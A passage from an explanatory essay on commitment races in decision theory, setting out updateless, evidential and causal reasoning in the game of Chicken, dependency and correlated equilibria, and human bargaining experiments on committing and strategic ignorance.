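| Alice reconsiders and swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice's revised prior is one half, the policy that looks best to her is exploitable, and she expects to lose five times as much with the only unexploitable policy. Macé and colleagues would rather she follow her revised prior and accept sometimes being exploited.

That is good advice only if the revised prior is sensible. If 2% of predictors are crazy and Alice sets her prior at one half, she yields to all of them and loses 1 each time, when she could have lost 0.2 on average. The model takes the method of setting priors as given. Macé and colleagues mention a popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, under which someone who discovers a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. But the rule puts no direct limit on the probability of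 the new possibility, so it doesn't determine whether Alice's prior should be above or below 1/10.

Kokotajlo thought the race would return because agents could act crazy in ways that others hadn't imagined, making the others revise their priors and give in. A defender of the model answered that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along, since she would then have chosen to swerve and normal predictors would have exploited that too. The defender added that others gain an incentive only to tell her things she would have wanted to know from the beginning. Kokotajlo asked how this was less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, since anyone who gives in to threats could say they would have chosen to give in if they had known what was coming.

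The defender is right that if Alice knows more than 1/10 of predictors are crazy, she loses less by yielding than by crashing. But the defender also assumes that one predictor's behaviour doesn't distort her estimate of how common crazy predictors are, and an opponent that wants her to swerve has a strong incentive to distort it.

Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind for good. It might do so because staying open takes more computation, or because it could come to hold beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. It might also expect others to treat it differently, since a closed mind may be easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective. An agent with this last reason would want to close its mind before the others had settled on their own policies, so it would be back in a commitment race.

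### What an agent gives up by learning about its opponent

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that no version of updatelessness escapes a trade-off. An agent that lets its choice depend on the other's can avoid a crash, but it gives the other some control over what it does, as the driver with a visible scanner does. If it instead ignores the other's choice, it keeps its bargaining power but may crash if its prior was wrong. The same trade-off applies to thinking about an opponent, which can reveal as much as looking at it.

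Soto replied that having the agent learn everything first and decide afterwards which facts to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, its opponent can influence it again; otherwise, the agent is relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has nothing to do with refusing to learn or fearing information. To an updateless agent, learning means responding to new facts as its past self would have wanted. It should therefore never need to stay ignorant, unless an opponent would punish it for knowing something even though the opponent would lose by doing so.

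Soto accepted this, and said he had caricatured updateless agents in places to simplify the explanation. He had meant that such an agent decides in advance which facts it will let change its actions. An updateless driver can see without fear that the other driver's steering wheel is missing, but his policy still has to specify whether he swerves when he sees it. If the policy is to swerve, others can exploit him, and if it is not to swerve, he may crash. Soto knew of no rule that makes this choice correctly whatever the agent believes, so agents with different priors will choose different policies, which may conflict.

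Another participant suggested a compromise in which an agent ignores what it observes when choosing its policy but takes full account of anything it works out by thinking. The agent would then never have a reason to stop thinking, and races would come to a reasonable end. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between observing and calculating. He also thought other agents might not adopt the compromise if they saw an advantage in ignoring some of their own conclusions.

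Demski had described a related problem for updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent that can't foresee every consequence of its beliefs has to think before it can choose a policy, and thinking longer is a kind of updating. If it stops early, its beliefs may be poor. The best theory he knew of for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed in a short time. Kokotajlo had the same worry about open-minded updatelessness. He thought it might ease the part of the race that comes from observing others, but that agents would still race in their reasoning.

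Another objection was that updateless agents can't race, because neither decides first. Each agent is a fixed procedure, and by calculating, it only discovers what it was always going to decide. Soto replied that the agents don't know the result while they are still calculating. If one believes that settling on an aggressive policy makes the other more likely to yield, it has a reason to settle quickly.

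Greater intelligence may not help either. As an AI becomes more capable, it gets better at beating humans at Go, but beating a copy of itself gets no easier. Soto thought bargaining was more like playing the copy, because agents that get better at coordinating also get better at tricking each other out of a slightly larger share. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same kind of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

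Soto also doubted that conflict would favour strongly updateless agents. Such an agent risks a lot on its prior being right, and one bad crash might destroy it, while an agent that adapts survives to play again. But an agent that always adapts may lose most of its resources to bullies. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

### Two updateless drivers

DiGiovanni's objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* holds even if updatelessness works as its supporters hope. He also has doubts about whether it does. Deciding on the latest information works well in nearly every other situation, so an agent might find the habit hard to break at the critical moment. It would also have to work out in retrospect which policy had been best, and convince others that it really was updateless.

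DiGiovanni agrees that an agent that could do all this might avoid foolish commitments. For example, an open-minded AI that had insisted on one formula for fair division only because it had never considered another could correct this mistake when it heard of the second. But DiGiovanni doesn't think such mistakes are the fundamental problem. Two updateless agents who both refuse to let the other's demand affect their own again face the simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to go straight if, under its prior, the other will probably swerve, and nothing guarantees that the two priors match.

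With the payoffs in the first table, if the first driver's prior gives the second a 95% chance of swerving, and the second's prior gives the first a 50% chance, the first goes straight and the second swerves. If both priors are 95%, both drivers go straight and crash, as ordinary drivers with those expectations would. Updateless drivers still crash even if they see the mistake in time, because each has a policy of not swerving in exactly this situation.

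In the model with Alice, a crazy predictor is one that dares whatever her policy is. Another updateless driver who has settled on always daring counts as a crazy predictor. To estimate how common crazy predictors are, Alice therefore has to estimate how many drivers have reasoned as she has. If every driver thinks that fewer than one in ten always dare, they will all always dare, and their estimate will be wrong.

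In 2019, Demski described what happens when two updateless agents meet. An updateless agent can bully agents who adapt, or refuse to be bullied by them. But two updateless agents are like people who write their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which he thought was a bad way to coordinate. Each wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own, yet wants to choose its policy before learning anything. He called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Their task is also harder because a complete policy is more difficult to work out than a single action, and they are trying to settle it sooner.

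A commenter on Soto's argument concluded that updatelessness isn't really to blame. The commenter thought decision theory can give people what they want from it only in simple situations, chiefly those with a single player, and that games with several players can't be reduced to that case. Soto largely agreed, but thought practical measures might still make the problem much smaller.

A single agent can coordinate with its past and future selves because they all start from the same prior. Demski saw no good reason to expect separate agents to share a prior. People often have similar expectations because they have learned a lot about the same world, but an updateless agent sets aside much of what it has learned when it chooses a policy. He suggested that agents might instead learn from experience which kinds of information to ignore. Their priors would then reflect the world they share and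 be more likely to match, although he was unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

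## Whether one driver's choice is evidence of the other's: correlation and causal decision theory

Two drivers with matching priors can still crash. If each is 95% sure that the other will swerve, both go straight. They might avoid the crash if each treated her own choice as evidence of the other's. But as Kokotajlo noted in the exchange about blindfolds, they may not think their choices are strongly correlated, and even if they do, they may crash because they reason causally.

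### Two probabilities instead of one

A causal driver needs only p, the probability that the other driver will swerve. An evidential driver needs two probabilities. Let a be the probability that he swerves if she swerves, and b the probability that he swerves if she goes straight. These can differ even though neither driver influences the other. Her expected payoff from going straight is

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−10) = 11b − 10,

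and her expected payoff from swerving is

a × 0 + (1 − a) × (−1) = a − 1.

She goes straight when 11b − a is above 9. If her choice is not evidence of his, a and b both equal p, and the condition becomes p > 0.9. Otherwise b matters much more than a, because b determines the risk of a crash. Whatever a is, she swerves if b is below 9/11 (about 82%) and goes straight if b is above 10/11 (about 91%).

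Suppose a driver thinks that she and the other driver each have a 95% chance of swerving, but that he would swerve only 70% of the time when she goes straight. For his overall chance to be 95%, he must swerve about 96.3% of the time when she swerves, since 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.963 ≈ 0.95. With these beliefs, the two theories lead to opposite choices.

| | Value of going straight | Value of swerving | Choice |
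|---|---|---|---|
| Causal driver | 0.45 | −0.05 | Go straight |
| Evidential driver | −2.3 | −0.04 | Swerve |

The causal driver also knows about the 70%. But her going straight would not make the other driver any less likely to swerve, so she uses 95% for both acts.

A much weaker correlation would also change the evidential driver's mind. Suppose she gives probability t to the other driver's being an exact copy of her, who will do whatever she does, and thinks that anyone else would swerve with probability 0.95. Then b is 0.95(1 − t) and a is t + 0.95(1 − t), so she goes straight only if

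9.5 − 10.5t > 9, or t < 1/21.

A 5% chance of meeting a copy is enough to make her swerve. If she were certain that every driver who isn't a copy would swerve, the chance would have to exceed one in eleven. If a crash loses each driver c points, this second threshold is 1/(c + 1), so when c is 1,000 she swerves if the chance of meeting a copy exceeds one in 1,001. Even a weak correlation can therefore lead drivers to swerve, as long as they reason evidentially and the correlation makes them more likely to choose alike.

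### Exact copies

Suppose the drivers are certain that they are exact copies. For an evidential driver, a is 1 and b is 0, so going straight is worth −10 and swerving is worth 0, and both drivers swerve. If they are causal drivers who each start out 95% confident that the other will swerve, each values going straight at 0.45 and swerving at −0.05, so both go straight and crash. Each knows that the other will make the same choice, but doesn't think her own choice can affect the other's.

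Causal copies can also do badly if they randomise. In the mixed equilibrium each swerves with probability 0.9, and with separate random draws they crash in 1% of games. But two copies of a program may generate their "random" numbers by the same calculation and so get the same draw. Both then swerve in 90% of games and crash in the other 10%. Each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1, which is what she would get by always yielding to someone who goes straight. Causal reasoning gives her no reason to avoid this, because both acts have the same expected payoff when p is 0.9.

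This can happen even if the drivers don't use a random device. Allan Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) suggests that the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium might describe only what each player believes about the other. In Chicken, some drivers might always swerve and the rest always go straight, with no driver able to tell which kind they are facing. If nine in ten always swerve, drivers paired at random crash 1% of the time, but exact copies crash 10% of the time because they are always the same kind.

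### Expecting the other driver to foresee and yield

Evidential reasoning doesn't always prevent a crash, because b can also be high. Suppose a driver expects the other to foresee her choice and make the best response to it. She then expects him to swerve if she goes straight, so b is 1, and to go straight if she swerves, so a is 0. Going straight is therefore worth 1 to her and swerving is worth −1, so she goes straight. If two evidential drivers reason this way, they crash.

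Gibbard examined this way of reasoning in a reply to fellow philosopher Edward McClennen. Game theorists often assume that a rational player, while still deliberating, is convinced that her opponent will have foreseen whatever she concludes. McClennen argued that this assumption would justify a rule of choosing as if one moved first and the opponent then responded. He rejected the assumption because the rule is plainly foolish when both players move at once. Gibbard agreed that the rule was foolish but argued that it doesn't follow from the assumption.

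He distinguished two ways to understand "if I go straight, he will expect it". The epistemic reading describes what the driver should conclude on learning that she is going to go straight, and the subjunctive reading describes what would happen if she were to go straight. Gibbard illustrated the difference with arithmetic. He has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is slow at sums but always right. He can therefore accept that if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer. But marking $130 to get more money would be wishful thinking, because the total is $125 whatever he marks.

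A driver may likewise believe that there is one rational way to play and that the other driver knows what it is. If she ends up going straight, she can conclude that this was rational and that he expected it. But while she is still deciding, she can't assume that he will have expected whatever she chooses. If the rational choice for her is to swerve, he expects her to swerve and is going straight himself, so they will crash if she goes straight too.

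Gibbard makes the same point with two requirements on a strategy. The standard one is that a strategy must do at least as well against the best reply to it as any alternative would do against that same reply. The requirement he calls "silly" instead compares the payoffs that strategies get when each faces its own best reply. With the payoffs used here, the comparison is as follows.

| Driver's choice | Other's best reply | Payoff | Payoff from switching, if the reply stays the same |
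|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Swerve | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve | Go straight | −1 | −10 |

Under the silly requirement, each driver compares 1 with −1, so both go straight and crash. Under the standard requirement, each driver compares the two payoffs within each row, and both choices pass. Gibbard refutes a bad argument for going straight, but a driver who accepts his analysis still doesn't know whether to swerve.

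An evidential reasoner could answer the charge of wishful thinking. Gibbard is reliable when he adds up, but that gives him no reason to trust an answer he picked for its size. Similarly, a driver who goes straight because she expects the other to foresee it should consider where that expectation came from. If the other driver can make the same argument, the fact that it persuaded her is evidence that it has persuaded him too, and b should be much lower than 1.

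Gibbard's argument is also less decisive if the other driver can simulate her, like the predictor that Alice faced, because it is then more plausible that he would have foreseen whatever she chose. A causal theorist will reply that the simulation is over by the time she acts, so she can't affect it. A defender of updateless choice will say that she is also choosing what the simulation does. Even if that is right, only one of the two drivers can win this way.

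In ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana, two players jump and land on one foot. One tries to match the other's foot, and the other tries to avoid a match. Gibbard's paper argues that two robots playing ampeh can't both predict each other in time to respond, even if they can read each other's programs, because one would then ensure a match and the other would prevent it. Chicken has no such contradiction. If both drivers predict correctly and respond as well as they can, one swerves and the other goes straight. Either driver could be the one who swerves, so perfect prediction on both sides would rule out a crash without determining who yields.

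### Causal drivers who revise their beliefs as they think

The causal copies crashed because they acted on their first calculation. If they had thought longer, each might have noticed that she was leaning towards going straight and that the other probably was too. Skyrms (1990) built a theory of "dynamic deliberation" in which a decision-maker learns from the progress of her own reasoning and then recalculates.

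According to *Dynamic Deliberation* (2023), this work began in 1982, when Brian Skyrms compared evidential and causal versions of such deliberation. In the causal version, each player starts undecided, with some probability of choosing each act. She calculates which acts would do better than her current mixture and shifts some probability towards them. Skyrms assumes that everyone knows both players' starting points and rules for revising. As *Dynamic Deliberation* explains, each player can then work through the other's calculation too and use the result as her new estimate of what he will do. Under these assumptions, deliberation settles only at a Nash equilibrium.

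Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, set out rules of this kind that can be applied to Chicken. In a simple version, a driver finds the act that does better than her present mixture and calls the difference e. Its new probability is

(k × old probability + e) / (k + e),

where k measures how cautiously she revises. Take k to be 10 and let both drivers start with a 95% chance of swerving. Going straight is worth 0.45 and the present mixture is worth −0.025, so e is 0.475. The probability of going straight rises from 5% to about 9.3%. Both drivers make this change, so each now gives the other a 90.7% chance of swerving. After another round this falls to 90.1%, and it then approaches 90%, where neither act is better than the other.

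By thinking further, the drivers have moved from crashing for certain to playing the mixed equilibrium. They still crash 1% of the time if they make separate random draws, or 10% of the time if they are copies who share a single draw. Copies who follow evidential decision theory do better because they both swerve.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose one driver starts with a 95% chance of swerving and the other with a 94% chance. After one round, the first is at 91.5% and the second at 89.8%. The first now has a reason to swerve more often, because the second has fallen below 90%. The second has a reason to go straight more often, because the first is still above 90%. The gap grows each round until the first driver is sure to swerve and the second is sure to go straight, so the initial difference of one percentage point decides who wins. If the drivers could choose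 their starting points and show them to each other, each would want to be slightly more aggressive than the other.

If the drivers don't know each other's starting points, deliberation can lead to a crash. Suppose each thinks that she starts at 94% and the other at 95%. Each works through both sides of the problem and concludes that she will go straight and the other will swerve, so they reach different equilibria. Spohn and his co-authors describe players in this situation as "totally out of sync". They add that players can agree without knowing each other's initial beliefs if their separate starting points happen to lead to the same equilibrium.

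Drivers must also have enough time to think. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains that a decision-maker of this kind can't settle on an act that isn't an equilibrium of her deliberation, provided that processing takes negligible time and effort. That condition fails in a commitment race, where an agent who wants to commit first may stop after the first calculation, when going straight still appears to be worth 0.45.

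### Equilibria for correlated drivers

Skyrms's causal drivers learn from their own leanings, but at each step they still treat the other's choice as independent of theirs. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn dropped this assumption in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). He defined a dependency equilibrium as a set of probabilities for the four combinations of choices, in which each player gives positive probability only to acts that are best for her, given what each act indicates about the other player. In Chicken, a driver who might choose either act must therefore find them equally good, so 11b − a must equal 9.

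Mutual swerving is a dependency equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. Spohn proved that any combination of definite choices is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Mutual swerving meets this condition because each driver gets 0 when both swerve, compared with an expected −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

The proof for this case starts with drivers who almost always both swerve, but on very rare occasions play the mixed equilibrium instead. A driver who finds herself going straight can infer that this is one of the rare occasions. The other driver then swerves with probability 0.9, so going straight is worth −0.1. If she swerves, he almost certainly swerves too, and her expected payoff is almost 0, so she prefers to swerve. This remains true as the rare occasions become rarer, and in the limit both drivers always swerve.

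Robert Aumann had already developed another equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium, for players whose choices depend on each other. A mediator chooses a combination of acts at random, using odds that both players know, and tells each player only her own part. Neither player gains by disobeying if the other obeys. The shared coin that decides who yields in Chicken is a simple example. The driver told to yield knows that the other will go straight, so she obeys.

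The mediator can't always tell both drivers to swerve, because each would then know that the other was swerving and would go straight. A driver told to swerve obeys only if she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the other was told to go straight. So a mediator that treats the drivers equally and never causes a crash can tell both to swerve in at most nine games out of eleven.

Aumann's driver therefore reasons causally. Once she has her instruction, she treats the other driver's likely choice as fixed and checks whether a different act would do better. Spohn's driver also considers how the other's likely choice would differ if she chose differently. Aumann's equilibrium requires a signal that both drivers trust and interpret in the same way, while Spohn's requires no signal but does require that their choices already be correlated.

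Spohn compares the equilibria using a version of Chicken in which each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7.

| Type of equilibrium | Highest payoff that both players can get equally |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 5.25 |
| Dependency equilibrium | 6 |

Spohn had the idea 24 years before publishing this paper, but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. The obvious objection is that neither player's choice can affect the other's if they choose at the same moment. He answers that their choices could have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals in the prisoner's dilemma who have worked together for a long time and may have come to think alike. Their decisions could be correlated for that reason, even though the police have separated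 them and neither can influence the other.

A causal theorist may object that a free choice breaks any link with its past causes. Spohn and colleagues reply that people choose because of their beliefs and desires, and that the two drivers' beliefs and desires may have formed together. This explains how the choices could be correlated, but not why a driver should be guided by the correlation. A causal driver can accept that the choices have a common cause and still go straight, reasoning that nothing she does now will change what the other has decided.

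The theory also doesn't solve the problem of equilibrium selection, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Each driver can still insist on the equilibrium in which the other yields. Some dependency equilibria are much worse than mutual swerving. For example, suppose the first driver alone swerves in 45% of games, the second alone swerves in another 45%, and they crash in the remaining 10%. A driver who swerves gets −1 for certain. If she goes straight, the other swerves with probability 9/11, so her expected payoff is also −1. Since neither act is better, this is a dependency equilibrium, even though each driver would get 0 if both swerved.

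This is as bad as a dependency equilibrium can be. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player in one can expect less than the payoff they could guarantee for themselves, which in Chicken is −1. A crash therefore can't be certain in a dependency equilibrium. But the theorem applies only to players who share the same probabilities. Two drivers who each expect the other to foresee their choice and yield have incompatible beliefs, so it doesn't apply to them.

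Some philosophers have proposed a shorter argument that both drivers should swerve. It relies on the "mirror principle", which says that people in the same situation act in the same way. The drivers can then only both swerve or both crash, so they should obviously swerve. Spohn agrees with this conclusion in symmetrical cases but thinks the argument is too quick. The principle is equally consistent with both drivers going straight, and it is hard to apply to players in different situations, such as a lorry driver and a motorcyclist who have very different amounts to lose.

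### How much correlation to expect

If correlation makes drivers more careful, it might also make them less eager to commit early. In a 2009 discussion of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always choose to use less. Another participant objected that this isn't always safe, because the agent's decision to think less may be correlated with its opponents making the same decision.

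Suppose the payoffs are those of Chicken, an agent that stops thinking early insists on its demand, and an agent that thinks for longer yields to any demand it discovers. By the condition on a and b, an evidential agent will then stop early only if, after deciding to stop, it is still at least 82% confident that its opponent will keep thinking. If it thinks that opponents like itself will probably stop as well, it will keep thinking. A reader of Kokotajlo's post who found the remark years later thought that it might offer a way out of the race, but that having to decide on this basis how long an AI should think before committing would be "a really hairy thing to have to do".

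Yudkowsky thought computing power was a distraction, because the agents were competing over who moved first in logical time. He allowed that the correlation between their choices might apply to attempts to move first, and he took the fact that both players want to move first as a strong argument that neither will. But both could also try, and then they would crash. His argument works only if each agent sees its own attempt as evidence that the other is trying too.

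DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will usually be this similar. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he points out that agents may have to bargain over high stakes before they are capable enough to find the best way of reasoning. Even agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Two drivers who both follow evidential decision theory can therefore choose differently.

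He also doubts that there is a single best way to bargain, because how well a method works depends on whom an agent bargains with. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in easily will learn to make large demands, and one that has mostly met stubborn opponents will learn to compromise. Both may be very capable and still reason differently when they meet.

These are good reasons to doubt that most agents are exact copies, but an evidential driver doesn't need most of them to be. In the example above, a 5% chance of meeting a copy was enough to make her swerve. Another of DiGiovanni's points is harder to answer. An agent that is confident its opponent will give in has an incentive to make its own decision less correlated with the opponent's, if it can. If a driver knows that the other will swerve because he thinks they are alike, she can win by driving straight. The evidential argument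 for swerving therefore works only if the correlation persists after each driver notices that the other is relying on it.

People may also overestimate the correlation because they overlook what they already know. Spohn and colleagues suggest that a player could estimate it from past games by recording both players' choices in each game, not just how often the other player made each choice. Suppose a driver's records show that half of all days are wet. Each driver swerves 99% of the time on wet days and 85% of the time on dry days, with no other connection between their choices. Without knowing the weather, she would find that the other driver swerves about 92.5% of the time when she swerves (a) and 85.9% of the time when she goes straight (b). A causal driver would use the overall rate of 92% and go straight, while an evidential driver would swerve.

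But if she can see that the road is wet, she learns nothing more about his choice from her own, because the correlation came entirely from the weather. Both a and b are then 0.99, so she goes straight under either theory, and if he reasons the same way, they crash.

The "tickle defence" applies this idea to a person's own motives. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes people reckless and also makes smoking dangerous for them. Deciding to smoke would then be evidence of having the gene. On the tickle defence, someone who already knows how strongly she is tempted learns nothing more about her genes by giving in. Philosophers have used such arguments to show that evidential and causal decision theory usually agree. According to *Dynamic Deliberation*, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued for this by considering how people deliberate, but Skyrms thought odd features of evidential deliberation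 undermined their case.

DiGiovanni uses the tickle defence to argue that everyday choices rarely provide evidence about other people's behaviour that should affect what one does. For example, someone who is planning to betray a friend may give himself away by his expression. DiGiovanni argues that his expression changes because he has seriously considered the betrayal, so once he has considered it, going ahead provides no further evidence about whether the friend has noticed.

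In Chicken, this doesn't necessarily favour going straight. A driver who notices that she is tempted to go straight may conclude that the other is probably tempted too, and lower her estimate that he will swerve from 95% to 70%. The new estimate is the same whichever act she chooses, so a and b are both 0.7. Going straight is then worth −2.3 and swerving −0.3, so a causal driver swerves as well. The tickle defence makes the two theories agree, but which act they favour depends on what she has learned from the temptation.

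The defence is weaker for exact copies. A driver may know all her motives and still not know what she will decide until she has finished thinking, and her decision then gives her new information about her copy. DiGiovanni claims only that people usually know their motives well enough to remove any correlation that should affect their decision. How well they need to know them depends on the stakes. If a crash is a thousand times worse than losing, a correlation too weak to matter in ordinary life could make an evidential driver swerve.

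Agents might also come to act as if they were correlated without reasoning about it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that evolution can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if individuals tend to meet others of their own type, for example because they live among relatives. The same holds for swerving in Chicken. Suppose each animal meets one of its own type with probability t and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The population settles at 90% swerving when t is zero and about 95% when t is 5%. Once t reaches 1/11, the animals that go straight die out. An evidential driver who was sure that everyone except a copy of her would swerve would also swerve once the probability of facing a copy reached 1/11. But the evolutionary mechanism helps only animals that actually meet their own type often enough.

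Agents that learn by trial and error may come to treat their choices as independent of their opponents'. DiGiovanni cites an argument by Scott Garrabrant about an evidential agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent sometimes betrays its opponent at random to find out what happens. The opponent can't predict these random choices, so it usually cooperates and the agent gains by betraying it. The agent concludes that its choice is independent of its opponent's, and learns to betray. A driver who experimented in the same way would find that the other driver often swerved when she went straight at random, even if her deliberate choices were closely correlated with his.

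Causal agents can sometimes achieve the same result without this correlation. DiGiovanni describes programs that read each other's code before acting, which gives each a causal influence on what the other does. In Chicken, a driver could install a program that swerves if the other car is running an identical program and otherwise goes straight. Two drivers with this program both swerve. Neither driver would gain by installing a different one, because the other car would then go straight and she could get at most −1. But if the two programs differ by a single comma, both cars go straight. DiGiovanni mentions less brittle versions that check how the other program will behave and can cooperate even when the code differs. The drivers would still have to choose compatible programs before they met.

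## What experiments show about committing, looking away and shared signals

Economists have tested parts of these arguments with people playing for money. They have studied whether players yield to someone who has moved first, whether players choose not to look, and whether a shared signal stops them from colliding. More recently, researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into similar games.

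### Yielding to whoever moves first

Bagwell's theory implies that a first mover can lose the advantage if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 142 people in Berlin. A leader chose an aggressive or a mild move, and a follower then chose to hold back or press on. They earned the following amounts in German marks, with the leader's payoff first.

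| | Follower holds back | Follower presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is mild | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader does better with the mild move whatever the follower does. An aggressive move helps the leader only if the follower sees it and holds back. When followers had a perfect view, they held back in 69 of the 77 games in which the leader was aggressive. In the other eight they pressed on, and both players got their worst payoffs. One follower accounted for four of those eight games.

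Followers resisted far too rarely to make aggression unprofitable. They would have had to press on more than half the time. Yudkowsky's enforcer in Chicken needs to refuse to yield only a little more than one time in eleven, but people might refuse less often when a crash would hurt them too.

In two other versions, leaders drew a numbered chip that determined whether the follower received a true or false report of their move. The report was false 1% of the time in one version and 10% in the other. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders were aggressive by the fifth and last round. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 were aggressive in the first round and 14 were by the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, 9 of 11 leaders ended up aggressive. Followers who received a report of aggression pressed on in only 16 of 212 cases, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always have ignored the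 report.

These results support Kokotajlo's assumption that agents adapt to commitments they can see, even imperfectly. But leaders needed several rounds to learn this, and two powerful agents might meet only once. The experiment also did not include a race to commit, because Huck and Müller decided who would lead and the follower could not commit first.

### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, came close to testing the blindfold. They had 254 people in Copenhagen play a bargaining game for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Player A demanded a share of 100 points, then player B did the same. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player received what they demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing.

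In one version, B first decided whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this decision before making the demand. In another, A didn't learn whether B would look. The average results were as follows.

| | A demands | B demands | A earns | B earns | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B visibly looks away | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 7.6 |
| B visibly looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 22.9 |
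| B looks away unseen | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 54.8 |
| B looks unseen | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 19.7 |

Wearing a blindfold raised B's earnings by about 15 points when A could see it and lowered them by about 12 when A couldn't. When A didn't know about the blindfold, A asked for about 60 and B for about half, so their demands were often incompatible and more than half of the money was lost. This result comes from only about 60 games, involving the minority of players who chose to look away when it couldn't help them, but it shows that a commitment can be very costly when the other side doesn't know about it.

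When A could see B's decision, most B players learned to look away. Fewer than 40% did so at first, but more than 85% did by the end. When A couldn't see the decision, about 18% looked away on average. In a third version, A made a demand before B decided whether to look, and an average of 11% looked away.

These findings fit the earlier conclusion that a blindfold's value depends on whether the other side can see it. But the visible blindfold worked so well because an equal split was available and obvious. Both players asked for exactly 50 in nearly nine out of ten cases. Mutual swerving, the closest equivalent of an equal split in Chicken, isn't stable in the same way.

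A earned about the same whether or not B visibly looked, because players who saw a greedy demand often rejected it. In a version where B always saw A's demand, about 22% of B players who faced a demand for 65 asked for more than the 35 left to them. At a demand for 80, about 70% asked for more than was left. The B players who asked for too much behaved more like Yudkowsky's enforcer than like Kokotajlo's coward.

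Only one player in each pair could wear the blindfold, so the experiment doesn't show whether two people would race to put one on. Poulsen and Roos describe an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006) in which two players, acting as firms, could each set their output in the first period or wait until the second. Moving in the first period was better whatever the other firm did, but a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell only slowly. People may therefore be slower to race than the theory predicts, though software designed to look for such advantages might not be.

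Looking can also encourage the other side to demand more. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2007) describes an experiment in which a responder set the smallest offer they would accept while the proposer decided whether to learn that figure for free. A proposer who learns it does best to offer exactly that amount, so the responder has a reason to set it high. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports that responders in this experiment did set higher minimums than when proposers could not learn the figure. About a third of proposers stayed uninformed and offered half.

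*Can Information Backfire?* (Poulsen and Tan, 2004), an earlier version of the study, found that letting proposers see the responder's minimum for free lowered proposers' average earnings and raised responders', though by less than theory predicts. More proposers chose to look as the experiment went on. Responders set their minimums without knowing whether the proposer would look, so an individual proposer couldn't influence them by looking away. The responder's minimum was a binding commitment, and the possibility that proposers would read it was enough to make responders bolder.

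### When ignorance excuses a bad offer

An agent may also look away so that others judge it less harshly. Conrads and Irlenbusch studied this with 592 people in Cologne, who each played once. A proposer chose one of two offers, and a responder either accepted it or left both players with nothing. The proposer always earned more from the first offer. A random draw determined whether that offer was also good for the responder or gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1. In the second case, the alternative was a nearly equal split.

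The responder always knew the result of the draw. The proposer's knowledge varied, and so did the share of responders willing to accept the €1 offer.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Willing to accept €1 |
|---|---|
| Automatically informed of the draw | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Had no way to learn the draw | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to learn the draw | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to learn the draw | 7 of 12 (58%) |
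| Tried to learn the draw and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Didn't know the draw, but might have tried to learn it | 21 of 31 (68%) |

The last two rows come from a version in which half of all attempts to learn the draw failed, so responders couldn't tell deliberate ignorance from bad luck. Responders seem to have given ignorant proposers the benefit of the doubt. But the groups were small, and in direct comparisons none of the three gaps between informed and ignorant proposers was significant at the 5% level.

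About a quarter of proposers chose not to learn the draw when responders might hear about it, compared with 12% when responders would never know. Some proposers evidently hoped to use ignorance as an excuse. Of the 23 who stayed ignorant in the version where responders knew this for certain, 19 expected responders to accept the bad offer.

This resembles the exception in the April 2025 post for opponents who commit before realising that others would yield. People also seem inclined to excuse harm done in ignorance, so anyone who can pass off deliberate ignorance as accidental may benefit. But these proposers didn't know how much the responder would earn, while the blindfolded driver doesn't know what the other driver has committed to. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would accept €1 from either kind of proposer, so the result applies to AI systems only if they care about intentions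 or have adopted a policy of punishing bad ones.

### Signals that tell each driver what to do

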